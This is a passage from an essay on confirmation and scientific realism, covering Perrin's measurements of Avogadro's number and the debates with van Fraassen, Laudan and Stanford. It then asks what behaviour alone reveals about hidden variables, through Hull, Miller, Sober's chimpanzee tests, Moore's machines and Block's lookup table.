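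Boyle's law follows from two models of a gas, one with moving molecules and the other with Newton's stationary particles that repel their neighbours. If a physicist gives the first model a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, and ignores all others, confirming the law leaves those probabilities unchanged, however accurate the measurements, because the law has a probability of 1 under both models. If the physicist also considers models that do not imply the law, confirming it can make both of these models more probable, but it still gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

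Now suppose that somebody finds small grains in a fluid that never stop moving. The moving molecules make this certain. With stationary particles it has a probability of only 0.1, because something else would have to be pushing the grains. The new probability of the model with moving molecules is

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.71

Another result of an unrelated kind, with the same two probabilities, would raise the model's probability to 0.96. Repeating the first observation would raise it much less, because a physicist who believes the particles are stationary, but has once seen the grains keep moving for whatever reason, will expect to see it again. Carnap was therefore right to value variety of evidence.

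The same arithmetic applies to the claim about the diamond. Suppose the kinetic theory has a probability of 0.2, the diamond claim has a probability of 0.01, and the two are independent. If gauge readings double the probability of the theory to 0.4, they also double the probability of both being true, from 0.002 to 0.004. But the probability of the diamond claim stays at 0.01.

It can also distribute the blame for a failure. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary assumption has 0.6, again independently. Together they imply a result that does not occur, and this failure is equally likely whether the model, the assumption or both are false. The model's probability then falls only to 0.78, while the assumption's falls to 0.13. In 1860 Maxwell had more reason to trust the auxiliary assumption than the model. Newton's mechanics had succeeded for almost two centuries and molecules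 were still a conjecture, so he reasonably blamed the molecules, though he turned out to be wrong.

### Perrin's case for molecules

The botanist Robert Brown reported in 1827 that microscopic particles in water move about irregularly without ever coming to rest. Several people suggested that molecules were knocking them about, but few physicists paid attention until Louis-Georges Gouy's experiments of 1888. *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (Perrin, 1909) recounts how Gouy eliminated the other explanations. The motion continued at night in a country cellar, so passing traffic was not shaking the water. It continued when he carefully kept the temperature even, and two neighbouring particles moved independently, so currents were not carrying them. Cutting the light a thousandfold made no difference. In Bayesian terms, Gouy lowered the probability that the motion would occur if there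 were no moving molecules.

Jean Perrin also wanted numbers, so he prepared an emulsion of tiny, equal spheres of gamboge, a plant resin, and counted them under a microscope at different heights. Air gets thinner with altitude because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin supposed that his grains would behave like very large molecules, with the same mean energy as the molecules around them, and would thin out in the same way over a much smaller distance. In one series he counted about 13,000 grains at four levels, each 30 micrometres above the last. The counts were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, roughly halving at each step.

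This rate of thinning gives Avogadro's number, *N*, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance:

*N* = *RT* ln(*n*₀/*n*) ÷ [*V*(*Δ* − *δ*)*gh*]

Here *n*₀ and *n* are the counts at two levels a distance *h* apart, *V* is the volume of a grain, *Δ* and *δ* are the densities of the grain and the water, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Everything on the right can be measured. Perrin's best value was 7.05 × 10²³. He repeated the experiments with a second resin, mastic.

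A different method uses the distance a single grain wanders. *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* gives the formula that Einstein derived in 1905, which can be written

⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt* ÷ (3π*ηaN*)

where ⟨*x*²⟩ is the mean square displacement in one direction during a time *t*, *η* is the viscosity of the fluid and *a* is the radius of the grain. A grain half a micrometre in radius typically wanders about five micrometres in half a minute in water at room temperature, and only twice as far in two minutes. Perrin's student Chaudesaigues tracked most of the gamboge grains, and the result for *N* was 7.15 × 10²³.

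*N* can also be calculated from the decay of radium, without using grains. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had found that a gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles a second, so a mole, 226.5 grams, emits 7.7 × 10¹² a second. Radium's half-life was thought to be 2,000 years, which means that a fraction 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of its atoms would decay each second. If every decaying atom emits one particle, the number of atoms in the mole is 7.7 × 10¹² ÷ 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 7.06 × 10²³.

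Perrin collected these and other results in a table. He also listed two looser limits from the viscosity of gases, which put *N* between 4.5 and 20 × 10²³.

| Phenomenon | *N*, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases, with their exact compressibility | 6 |
| Grains at different heights | 7.05 |
| Wandering of grains | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
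| Mobility of ions in water | 6 to 15 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge on water droplets | 6 to 9 |
| Charge on dust particles | 6.4 |
| Total charge emitted by radium | 6.2 |
| Rate of decay of radium | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

Perrin argued that no unprejudiced person could see such diverse phenomena lead to the same result and remain hostile to the idea of molecules. He added that the experimenters could not have influenced one another, even unconsciously. For instance, the calculation from helium came after he had published his own.

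The methods should agree if molecules exist, because they all count the same things. If there are no molecules, *N* is not the number of anything, and there is no obvious reason why the blue of the sky and the decay of radium should give similar values for it. Suppose, for illustration, that without molecules each method's result was equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 10²² to 10²⁵. The chance of one result falling between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³ would then be about 3 per cent, and the chance of three independent results all doing so would be about 3 in 100,000.

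The agreement was less precise than it looks. The accepted value of *N* is 6.02 × 10²³, so Perrin's preferred figure of 7.05 × 10²³ was 17 per cent too high. The identical figure from radium was also too high, mostly because the half-life of radium is about 1,600 years, not 2,000. The exact match was therefore partly luck, and several other methods gave very wide ranges. But rough agreement is enough for the argument, and by 1913 Perrin had thirteen values, all between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³.

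Perrin's results persuaded many who had doubted that atoms exist. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had long refused to accept atoms, and *Perrin's Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro's Constant'* (2020) reports that the results changed his mind.

### Hacking's criterion

Ian Hacking proposed in 1983 that scientists have the best reason to believe in an entity when they can use it to produce effects in something else. He had watched physicists at Stanford search for free quarks, particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, on a supercooled metal ball. They adjusted the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or positrons, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them, then they are real", because the physicists were using electrons as a tool rather than testing whether they exist.

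This criterion supports belief in electrons without requiring belief in any complete theory of them, which is an advantage because theories of the electron have changed greatly. But it is too strict as a general test, because astronomers have good evidence for distant black holes, which nobody can use to do anything.

Hacking's criterion may also be too lenient. Engineers who believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, thought they were moving it from the boiler of a steam engine to the condenser. The engine worked, even though caloric does not exist. Hacking could answer that the engineers were only lighting fires and opening valves, and that nothing they did depended on heat being a fluid. This is reasonable, but it makes the criterion more like an ordinary test. Successful use supports belief in an entity only if the technique would probably have failed without the particular properties scientists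 attribute to it.

### Van Fraassen's reply

In 1980 Bas van Fraassen set out a very different view, which he called constructive empiricism. According to *Constructive Empiricism*, a chapter on his position, he took the central statements of a theory literally but held that one need not believe them. Earlier philosophers who denied that science describes unobservable things had usually reinterpreted its statements about them instead, as A. J. Ayer noted in the London Review of Books' *Saving the appearances*. On van Fraassen's view, a scientist who accepts the molecular theory has to believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true.

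Bayes's theorem can't refute him. One hypothesis is that molecules exist. Another is that they don't, but everything observable happens as if they did. Both hypotheses give any particular observation the same probability, so no observation changes the ratio of their probabilities. Also, if the molecular theory is true, it is empirically adequate, so it can't be more probable that the theory is true than that it is adequate.

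Realists think that a model's success also justifies believing in its unobservable entities, and they answer that the "as if" hypothesis was improbable from the start. J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1960s that if there were no electrons, it would be a cosmic coincidence for instruments to behave just as though there were. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument. Van Fraassen denies that every regularity needs such an explanation. Each side relies on a judgement, made before the evidence comes in, about how likely these patterns would be without the entities.

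Van Fraassen's view also goes beyond the evidence, as he grants in *The perils of Perrin*. To say that a theory is empirically adequate is to make a claim about every observable event in the history of the universe, which is far more than scientists have checked. He says the dispute is about the aim of science, not about whether molecules exist.

The same paper gives a rival account of what Perrin achieved. John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 contained quantities that chemists could not measure. They knew that about eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms, the ratio is sixteen. Chemists could not choose between these formulas without another assumption. Over the next hundred years, scientists added assumptions that connected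 more of the hidden quantities to measurements. For van Fraassen, a theory is empirically grounded when measurement can fix each of its important quantities and different ways of measuring the same quantity agree. On his account, Perrin completed the empirical grounding of the kinetic theory.

Van Fraassen stresses that the measurements count as measurements of molecules only for someone who already applies the theory. In his calculation from the grains, for example, Perrin assumed that they have the same mean energy as molecules. Van Fraassen is right, but the agreement is still evidence, because someone can assume a theory to calculate *N* in two ways and get conflicting answers. Jean-Baptiste Dumas ran into a conflict of this kind in the 1820s, when his measurements of the vapours of mercury and sulphur gave inconsistent atomic weights. Van Fraassen himself recounts the episode, and says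 that the results of measurement are "up to nature".

The best sceptical argument uses a point Perrin himself made. If one formula gives *N* from the motion of grains and another gives it from radium, we can set the two equal and eliminate *N*. The result connects two sets of observable quantities without mentioning molecules. With thirteen formulas, twelve such equations are enough to express all the agreement. A follower of van Fraassen can believe these equations without believing in molecules. But, as with Craig's axioms, finding them required the theory, and the follower has to accept all twelve without an explanation.

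In *On the question of realism*, the philosopher Penelope Maddy (2020) thinks the doubt is no longer warranted. Some scientists before Perrin questioned whether anyone could ever know about atoms, but his experiments answered that doubt, and cloud chambers and electron microscopes have since added better evidence. She does not rely on the general principle that we should believe the best explanation because, she argues, atoms were already part of the best theory in the nineteenth century and were still not fully confirmed. Van Fraassen replies that this history is oversimplified, since the theory Perrin used treated molecules as hard elastic balls and already disagreed with measurements of specific heats. This counts against believing everything in Perrin's model, but much less against believing that molecules exist.

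### Successful theories that were false

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that the success of a theory has often misled scientists. He listed twelve theories that he considered successful but whose central terms refer to nothing, including the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the theory that light is a wave in an "ether" filling all space. He guessed that for every successful theory whose entities we still believe in, there had been half a dozen successful theories whose entities we have since rejected.

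The ether is his strongest case. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize in Paris. The theory implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round disc's shadow, because waves from all parts of the edge travel equally far to that point and arrive in step. This was a surprising prediction, and an experiment showed the spot. By Carnap's standard and by Bayes's theorem, the result was excellent evidence for Fresnel's theory, even though the ether it assumed does not exist.

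Realists usually answer that the experiment supported only the part of the theory that the prediction needed. The bright spot depends on waves that add together and cancel, whatever they are waves in, and physicists still believe that light behaves this way. The ether was as irrelevant to the prediction as the diamond in Neptune, although this was much harder to recognise at the time. Laudan foresaw this answer and thought it would force realists to give up a great deal, because a highly successful theory could then contain central claims that nobody has tested. Realists can accept that loss by believing fewer claims. Kyle Stanford has pressed the harder problem of how to identify the irrelevant parts of a theory before a later theory reveals them.

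Other replies question the list. Philsoc (2021), a prize-winning student essay, reports Ludwig Fahrbach's argument that all the theory changes on it fall within the first 5 per cent of all scientific work. It also reports that Moti Mizrahi drew 40 past theories at random and found that scientists still accepted 29, had abandoned 6 and were debating 5. These figures weaken Laudan's guess about the proportion, but they do not show that the 29 are true, since a survey in 1850 would have counted the ether among the accepted theories.

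A list of successful false theories also can't show by itself how reliably success indicates truth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 theories are true, and 90 of the true ones succeed, along with 45 of the 900 false ones. A historian could then list 45 successful false theories, but two thirds of all successful theories (90 of 135) would still be true.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Stanford's own argument, published in 2006, is that scientists have often failed to consider the true theory. They often accept a theory because it fits the evidence better than any rival they know of, which is a good method only if the true theory is among those they consider. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds particles that gather in the reproductive cells and build the same part in the child. He did not consider that a parent and child might resemble each other because both develop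 from the same inherited material. Stanford found similar oversights in the work of Francis Galton and August Weismann. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes his argument as an induction from the history of all the sciences to present and future ones.

The earlier calculation about the gas gave the two models probabilities that added up to 1, which left no room for any other model. Suppose the physicist sets aside 0.3 for models nobody has thought of and divides the rest in the same proportion, with 0.14 for moving molecules and 0.56 for stationary particles. Once the grains are seen to keep moving, the probability of moving molecules depends on how well the unknown models would have predicted that observation. If the observation has a probability of 0.1 under those models, the probability of moving molecules rises to 0.62. If it has a probability of 1, the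 figure is only 0.28. Nobody can calculate which figure is right without knowing what the models are. But in both cases, moving molecules go from being a quarter as probable as stationary particles to two and a half times as probable.

In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) took up this problem with Sherri Roush, who agrees that unconsidered alternatives are the most serious challenge to realism. In *Inconceivable support relations*, Roush denies that the challenge succeeds. Sceptics have to claim that the evidence supports the unknown rivals as well as it supports the accepted theory. She argues that, on the best-known probabilistic definitions of support, this claim is either false or inconsistent with the view they want to base on it. She concludes only that we have to wait and see, not that our deepest theories are well confirmed.

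Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, treats Stanford's problem as a combination of two older ones, underdetermination and Laudan's kind of historical argument. He thinks a realist who believes only selected parts of a theory can answer both. It is also unclear how much of the history fits Stanford's pattern. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* points out that scientists had already conceived of the successors to some abandoned theories, and had adopted other abandoned theories by means other than eliminating rivals.

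In *"Atoms Exist" Is Probably True* (2015), Stanford accepts the statement in the title, a milder conclusion than his general argument might suggest. He thinks the real question is whether science will go through more changes as deep and unpredictable as those in its past. Maddy thinks their positions are much closer than the labels suggest. Someone can expect physicists to greatly revise their account of what atoms are and still believe that a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ of them.

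### When both sides accept the evidence

Van Fraassen agrees that Perrin's work ended the idea that physics might do better with a rival to atomic models, and says empiricists can welcome this as much as realists can. The two sides disagree about whether to believe in molecules, but they can agree on when an experiment favours one stated model over another.

An observation confirms a model only if competing models give it different probabilities and the experiment could have turned out differently. The auxiliary assumptions also need independent support. Perrin, for example, used a formula for a fluid's resistance to a falling sphere, and critics doubted that it held for grains as small as his. *Brownian Motion* recounts that he responded by checking the formula for those grains. If the model contains a hidden quantity, several methods with different likely errors should give about the same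 value for it.

The evidence for moving molecules over Newton's stationary particles met these conditions. Stanford's unknown alternatives do not affect that comparison, though they do affect how far anyone should trust the favored model. If two models give every result of a certain kind of experiment the same probability, more experiments of that kind will never distinguish them. For example, two machines with different interiors might always give the same outputs. Researchers would then need another kind of observation, such as opening the machines.

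## What can behaviour alone reveal about what is inside a system?

Someone who can't open a machine can still press its buttons and record what happens. The record may support the claim that a hidden variable connects the causes with the effects, and psychologists and philosophers have developed good tests for such variables. The record may not support the stronger claim that one particular mechanism is inside, because mathematicians have shown that machines with different mechanisms can behave identically forever.

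### Summaries and claims of existence

In the 1940s, psychologists called almost any unobserved quantity in a theory an "intervening variable". MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, argued for keeping that name for quantities that merely summarise descriptive laws, and using "hypothetical construct" for entities or processes that theorists claim exist. The electron is a hypothetical construct, while electrical resistance is an intervening variable, because to state a wire's resistance is only to state how much current a given voltage will produce.

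Their main example was Hull's habit strength, the lasting effect of an animal's training. Hull's equation for it is

*H* = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kw*)) × e^(−*jt*) × e^(−*ut′*) × (1 − e^(−*iN*))

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* is the delay before it, *t′* is the time between the stimulus and the response, and *N* is the number of rewards. The other letters are constants. An experimenter can control or measure all four quantities and check directly whether the strength of the response depends on them in this way. If it does, habit strength "exists" only in the trivial sense that the law holds. We could just as well name the last factor alone, or the product of any two. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways of grouping the four factors, all of which would fit any data equally well.

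If a psychologist claims that habit strength is a state of the rat's nervous system, habit strength becomes a hypothetical construct. The theory could then be false even if its equation is correct, just as the gas law could hold even if there were no molecules.

MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted hypothetical constructs but objected to introducing them unannounced. For example, psychoanalysts might define libido as a general term for sexual needs, which is harmless. Later they explain symptoms by saying that libido flows, is dammed up and returns to earlier channels. These explanations require something in the body that behaves like a fluid under pressure, and the nervous system has no channels to carry it.

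Even a pure summary can imply something that might be false, if it is used to predict more than one measure. In Hull's theory a single quantity, reaction potential, determines how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond and how long it continues to respond after the rewards stop. The theory therefore implies that these three measures rise and fall together. MacCorquodale and Meehl noted that it remained to be seen whether they do.

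Many later writers kept using "intervening variable" for both kinds of concept, so "hidden variable" is a safer term when it is still unclear whether the thing exists.

### Three causes and three effects of thirst

In *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts* (1959), Neal Miller showed why a psychologist might want a hidden variable. A rat seeks water after hours without a drink, after eating dry food, or after an injection of salt solution. The experimenter can measure how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine has to be in the water before it stops drinking. Connecting each of the three causes directly to each of the three measures takes nine links. If all the causes act through thirst, six links are enough, three into thirst and three out of it. With ten causes and ten measures, it would take 100 direct links, or 20 through thirst.

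Skinner's case against intermediate terms concerned a chain with one cause and one effect, where a hidden variable does not reduce the number of links. In Miller's example, a hidden variable reduces the number of links by three and also restricts what the experimenter can find.

A simple linear version shows the restriction. Suppose cause *i* raises thirst by *a*ᵢ units, and each unit of thirst raises measure *j* by *b*ⱼ. The effect of cause *i* on measure *j* is then *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ. If the three causes raise thirst by 2, 1 and 3 units, and each unit of thirst adds 5 bar presses a minute, 4 millilitres of water and 2 units of quinine, the effects are as follows.

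| Cause | Bar presses | Water drunk | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day without water | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| A dry meal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A salt injection | 15 | 12 | 6 |

Each row is a multiple of every other row. The model has three values of *a* and three of *b*, but doubling every *a* and halving every *b* leaves the table unchanged, so one of the six values only sets the unit for thirst. That leaves five free parameters for the table's nine entries. Once the experimenter fills in the top row and the left-hand column, the model predicts the other four entries. A salt injection, for example, must raise drinking by 15 × 8 ÷ 10 = 12 millilitres.

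The next table has the same top row and left-hand column, but a single variable could not produce it.

| Cause | Bar presses | Water drunk | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day without water | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| A dry meal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A salt injection | 15 | 6 | 12 |

A day without water adds 0.8 millilitres for every extra bar press, while a salt injection adds only 0.4. No values of *a* and *b* can produce both ratios. Either there are at least two hidden variables, or the salt affects some of the measures by another route.

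In 1950, Neal Miller, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson reported on rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. The rats ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but they worked less hard to get it and gave up sooner when quinine made it bitter. If hunger is a single quantity, it can't be both higher and lower than normal, so the amount eaten must depend on something else as well.

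Even when a table fits a single variable, nine separate links could have produced it if they happened to have the right strengths. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so a good fit is evidence for a single variable, and a larger table gives stronger evidence. But the fit does not reveal what the variable is. The variable called thirst could be the concentration of salt in the blood, the activity of some group of neurons, or a combination of several such things.

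Anyone who records behaviour in a table also has to decide which movements count as the same behaviour. Fodor, in *Explanations in Psychology*, pointed out that a rat has learned to press a bar whether it uses its left paw or its right, and whether it presses with three grams of force or six. A rat that has learned to swim to the right in a T-shaped maze may also run to the right without further training, and psychologists then count the two movements as the same behaviour. Fodor thought psychologists often have to classify movements by drives, goals and other unobserved states. If so, a table of "behaviour alone" may already depend on assumptions about what is inside the animal.

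### Sober's tests

In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a more general way to decide when data support a hidden variable, by testing a model with such variables against one without them. He explained the central idea again in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018). Data about one stimulus and one response can't show how many steps lie between them. But if the experimenter records two responses to the same stimulus, a model in which both depend on one hidden state can make different predictions from a model in which the stimulus produces each separately.

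Suppose an experimenter treats many animals in exactly the same way, and half of them enter a hidden state. Animals in that state show each of two responses with a probability of 0.9, and the others with a probability of 0.1. Each response then occurs in half of the animals. If the two responses were independent, a quarter of the animals would show both. With the hidden state, the proportion is

½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

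The extra cases are evidence of a common cause other than the treatment. Unlike Miller's table, this test needs only one treatment, but it fails if the treatment puts every animal in the same state, because the responses are then independent. The common cause may also be uninteresting, such as some animals being bolder than others and so more likely to give both responses.

In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober used a different method, called model selection. A model with more adjustable parameters can always fit existing data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but it may do so by fitting accidents that will not recur. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved, under fairly general assumptions, that we can estimate how well a model will predict new data from the same source by calculating

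log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and the logarithm is the natural one. This score is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than e, or about 2.7, times as probable. Nine separate links between the causes and effects of thirst use four more parameters than a single variable does, so they have to make the data more than e⁴, or about 55, times as probable. This is useful because real measurements scatter, and no real table would fit the single-variable model exactly.

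The method requires the parameters to be identifiable, meaning that the data, given the model, could fix their values. Sober's example is a straight line fitted to one point. Infinitely many lines pass through the point, so there is no single best-fitting line to score. In the thirst model, the products *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ are identifiable, but the separate values are not until somebody chooses a unit.

Sober emphasises that AIC estimates predictive accuracy, not truth. A model known to be false can score better than a true one if the true one has many parameters and there are few data. A good score for a model with a hidden variable is therefore a reason to use that variable in predictions, but we need a further argument to conclude that it exists.

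### Do chimpanzees know what others can see?

Sober's main application was to a dispute that began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. Psychologists call this ability mind-reading or "theory of mind".

Around 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello used competition for food to test whether chimpanzees know what others see. They put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room. Dominant chimpanzees do not let subordinates take their food. One piece of food was in the open, and the other was behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece, but this preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent. They were also more willing to take food if the dominant had not been there when the experimenter placed it, even if a different dominant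 had watched. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees know what others have and have not seen.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, objected that the experiments could not show that chimpanzees work out what others have seen. A chimpanzee that works out what a dominant has seen must start from something observable, such as the dominant's presence and the direction it faced. But it could use the same cues to follow a simpler rule, that dominants go after food they have faced. This rule gives the same prediction without any idea of seeing, so attributing a mental state adds nothing to the prediction. Better controls would not help, because every new control gives the chimpanzee a new observable difference to use.

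Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees have hidden variables, including abstract categories of behaviour that they reason with. In a later paper, Povinelli describes a chimpanzee about to crush a mango with a coconut, and argues that no one can explain what she does without supposing that she has lasting mental representations. The dispute is over whether any of those representations are about other minds.

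Sober pointed out that the mind-reading model may need fewer parameters than the behaviour-reading model. The mind-reading model has two: the probability that a subordinate takes food when it believes the dominant has seen the food, and the probability that it does so when it believes the dominant has not. In his behaviour-reading model, the subordinate has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, so there are six parameters. These figures are invented to illustrate the comparison.

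| Situation | Has the dominant seen the food? | Times taken in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque barrier | No | 38 |
| Absent when the food was placed | No | 32 |
| No opaque barrier | Yes | 12 |
| Transparent barrier | Yes | 18 |
| No transparent barrier | Yes | 15 |
| Present when the food was placed | Yes | 15 |

The mind-reading model fits these data with rates of 70 and 30 per cent. The six-parameter model matches all six rates exactly, which makes the data nearly six times as probable. Its four extra parameters would be justified only if it made the data at least 55 times as probable, so the mind-reading model scores better. If the first two figures had been 45 and 25, the six-parameter model would have made the data over 60,000 times as probable and scored much better.

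Experimenters can't observe beliefs, so Sober had to assume that each physical arrangement always produces the same belief. This assumption makes the parameters identifiable, but it also rules out the correlation between responses that his other test requires. A researcher who wants to use both tests will need a different assumption for each.

Sober's comparison also depends on which behaviour-reading model we choose. Robert Lurz suggested that chimpanzees might group all these situations by whether the food was in the dominant's direct line of gaze. A model based on this suggestion also needs only two parameters, so it would get the same score as the mind-reading model. The result would be evidence against the hypothesis that chimpanzees use a list of unconnected rules, but not against the hypothesis that they use a single general rule about behaviour.

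### Replies to the objection

In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Halina (2015) replied that Povinelli and Vonk's objection is a version of Hempel's theoretician's dilemma, with the chimpanzee as the theoretician. A mind-reader has to infer what another animal sees from an observable cue, then use that inference to predict the animal's behaviour. Any subject that can do both also has what it needs to predict the behaviour directly from the cue. No single experiment could rule out this direct route, even for a human subject.

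Halina responds by considering the experiments together. Chimpanzees act as if a competitor does not see the food when the competitor faces away, has its eyes closed or is behind an opaque barrier. If these situations have no observable feature in common, the best explanation is that the chimpanzees group them by the mental state the competitor has in all of them. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina adds that the alternative explanations critics propose currently lack independent empirical support.

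The comparison with Hempel works against the claim that no experiment could ever be evidence for mind-reading. But Hempel defended theoretical terms partly because they help scientists organise and extend their knowledge, and whether a chimpanzee has a concept of seeing does not depend on what psychologists find useful. The case for mind-reading therefore rests on Halina's argument from many experiments, and on whether line of gaze, or something like it, is common to all of them.

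Melis, Call and Tomasello let chimpanzees steal food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one, and through a silent trapdoor rather than a noisy one. Because noise has nothing to do with lines of gaze, the two tasks can help test whether a chimpanzee judges what the human will notice or follows a separate rule for each task. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, explains Sober's proposal to combine them. If the chimpanzee judges what the human will notice both times, then one that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the silent door immediately afterwards. If it follows separate rules, the two choices should be independent once the experimenter has fixed the conditions.

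Andrews doubts that the combined test would settle the matter. A behaviour-reader that has lost food both after making a noise and after coming into view might group these cases under "detected", and its choices of tunnel and door would then be correlated too. The idea of detection need not be an idea of a mental state, since litmus paper detects acid without having a mind.

Povinelli and Vonk suggested an experiment adapted from one by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee puts each of two buckets over her head. The red one leaves her in darkness, but she can see through the blue one. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg from either. She has never seen anyone else wear the buckets before, so if she begs from the person in the blue one, she can't be relying on what she has observed of other people's behaviour in them.

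Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues ran a test of this type in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019). Apes first experienced up close a barrier that was either opaque or see-through, but the two versions looked the same from a distance. They then watched a film in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and went behind such a barrier. While he was there, somebody moved the object and then took it away. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked towards the box where the man had seen the object go, as if they expected him to search there.

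Andrews had already objected to tests of this type that an ape that has worn an opaque bucket may have learned only that whoever wears it can't do things. The apes in the film experiment would need a more specific rule, that someone behind such a barrier will later act as if nothing had moved. That rule groups situations almost exactly as the concept of seeing does, so the experiments are good evidence that apes have a hidden variable which tracks what others can see. Under a definition that Povinelli himself proposed with Derek Penn in 2007, a variable that reliably tracks another animal's mental state is enough for mind-reading. If mind-reading also requires the ape to think of seeing as an experience that others have, no test so far has shown that apes can do it.

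### Moore's machines

The chimpanzee dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody has stated the rival mechanisms exactly. A simple machine's mechanism is easy to state exactly. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what experiments on such machines can reveal. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Its present state determines its output, and its present state and the next input determine its next state. The experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but can't look inside.

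Two machines each have a button and a lamp. The first has two states, "even" and "odd", and each press switches it between them. Its lamp is on in the odd state. The second has four states and counts presses from 0 to 3, then starts again from 0. Its lamp is on when the count is 1 or 3.

| Presses | State of the two-state machine | State of the counter | Both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | off |
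| 1 | odd | 1 | on |
| 2 | even | 2 | off |
| 3 | odd | 3 | on |
| 4 | even | 0 | off |

The lamps start in the same state, and every press changes both, including the press that takes the counter from 3 to 0, so they always match. No sequence of presses will show which machine is which. Even an experimenter who knows which machine is the counter can't tell from its lamp whether the count is 1 or 3.

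Model selection can't separate them either. Both machines fit every possible record perfectly, so preferring the two-state machine would not improve any prediction. We might still have a good reason to believe that the counter is inside, for example if the manufacturer makes only counters, but that reason would not come from watching the lamp.

Moore proved that if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, then among all the machines that behave exactly as it does, only one has the smallest number of states, apart from differences in how the states are named. For the counter, this is the two-state machine. Any machine that behaves the same way must have at least two states, corresponding to "even" and "odd", so the experimenter can learn from its outputs that the machine somehow keeps track of parity.

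Behaviour alone can't identify even the smallest machine equivalent to the one being tested without an assumption about the machine's size. Suppose a lamp switches on or off each time a button is pressed. After a thousand presses, the experimenter can't rule out a machine that alternates for a thousand presses and then leaves its lamp on for the next ten. Moore showed that for any finite experiment on any machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most, say, ten states and can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify the smallest equivalent machine.

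Recording more kinds of behaviour can help distinguish systems that work differently inside. Cummins's two multiplying machines gave the same answers at different speeds, so timing them can tell them apart. But timing can't distinguish machines that also match in speed, and an engineer could build such a machine by adding suitable delays.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block gave an extreme example of two mechanisms with the same behaviour. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and a machine that stores the list. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line.

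Ned Block imagined a machine that would converse as sensibly as its programmers but do nothing except look up strings of letters. He thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he was right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies, and no record of a conversation can establish that the system is intelligent.

A common objection is that nobody could build the machine. If a person types a hundred words and has ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted that the machine was physically impossible. He was arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable.

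The objection matters more to someone who wants to know what is inside an actual machine. Any physical system that can respond sensibly to so many different remarks must work out its replies from something far smaller than a complete list. Its behaviour and a limit on its size therefore rule out a pure lookup table, just as a limit on the number of states allowed Moore's experimenter to draw conclusions. A table remains possible for narrower tasks, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs, so a cheap memory chip could store all the products.

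### When outputs fix the weights of a neural network

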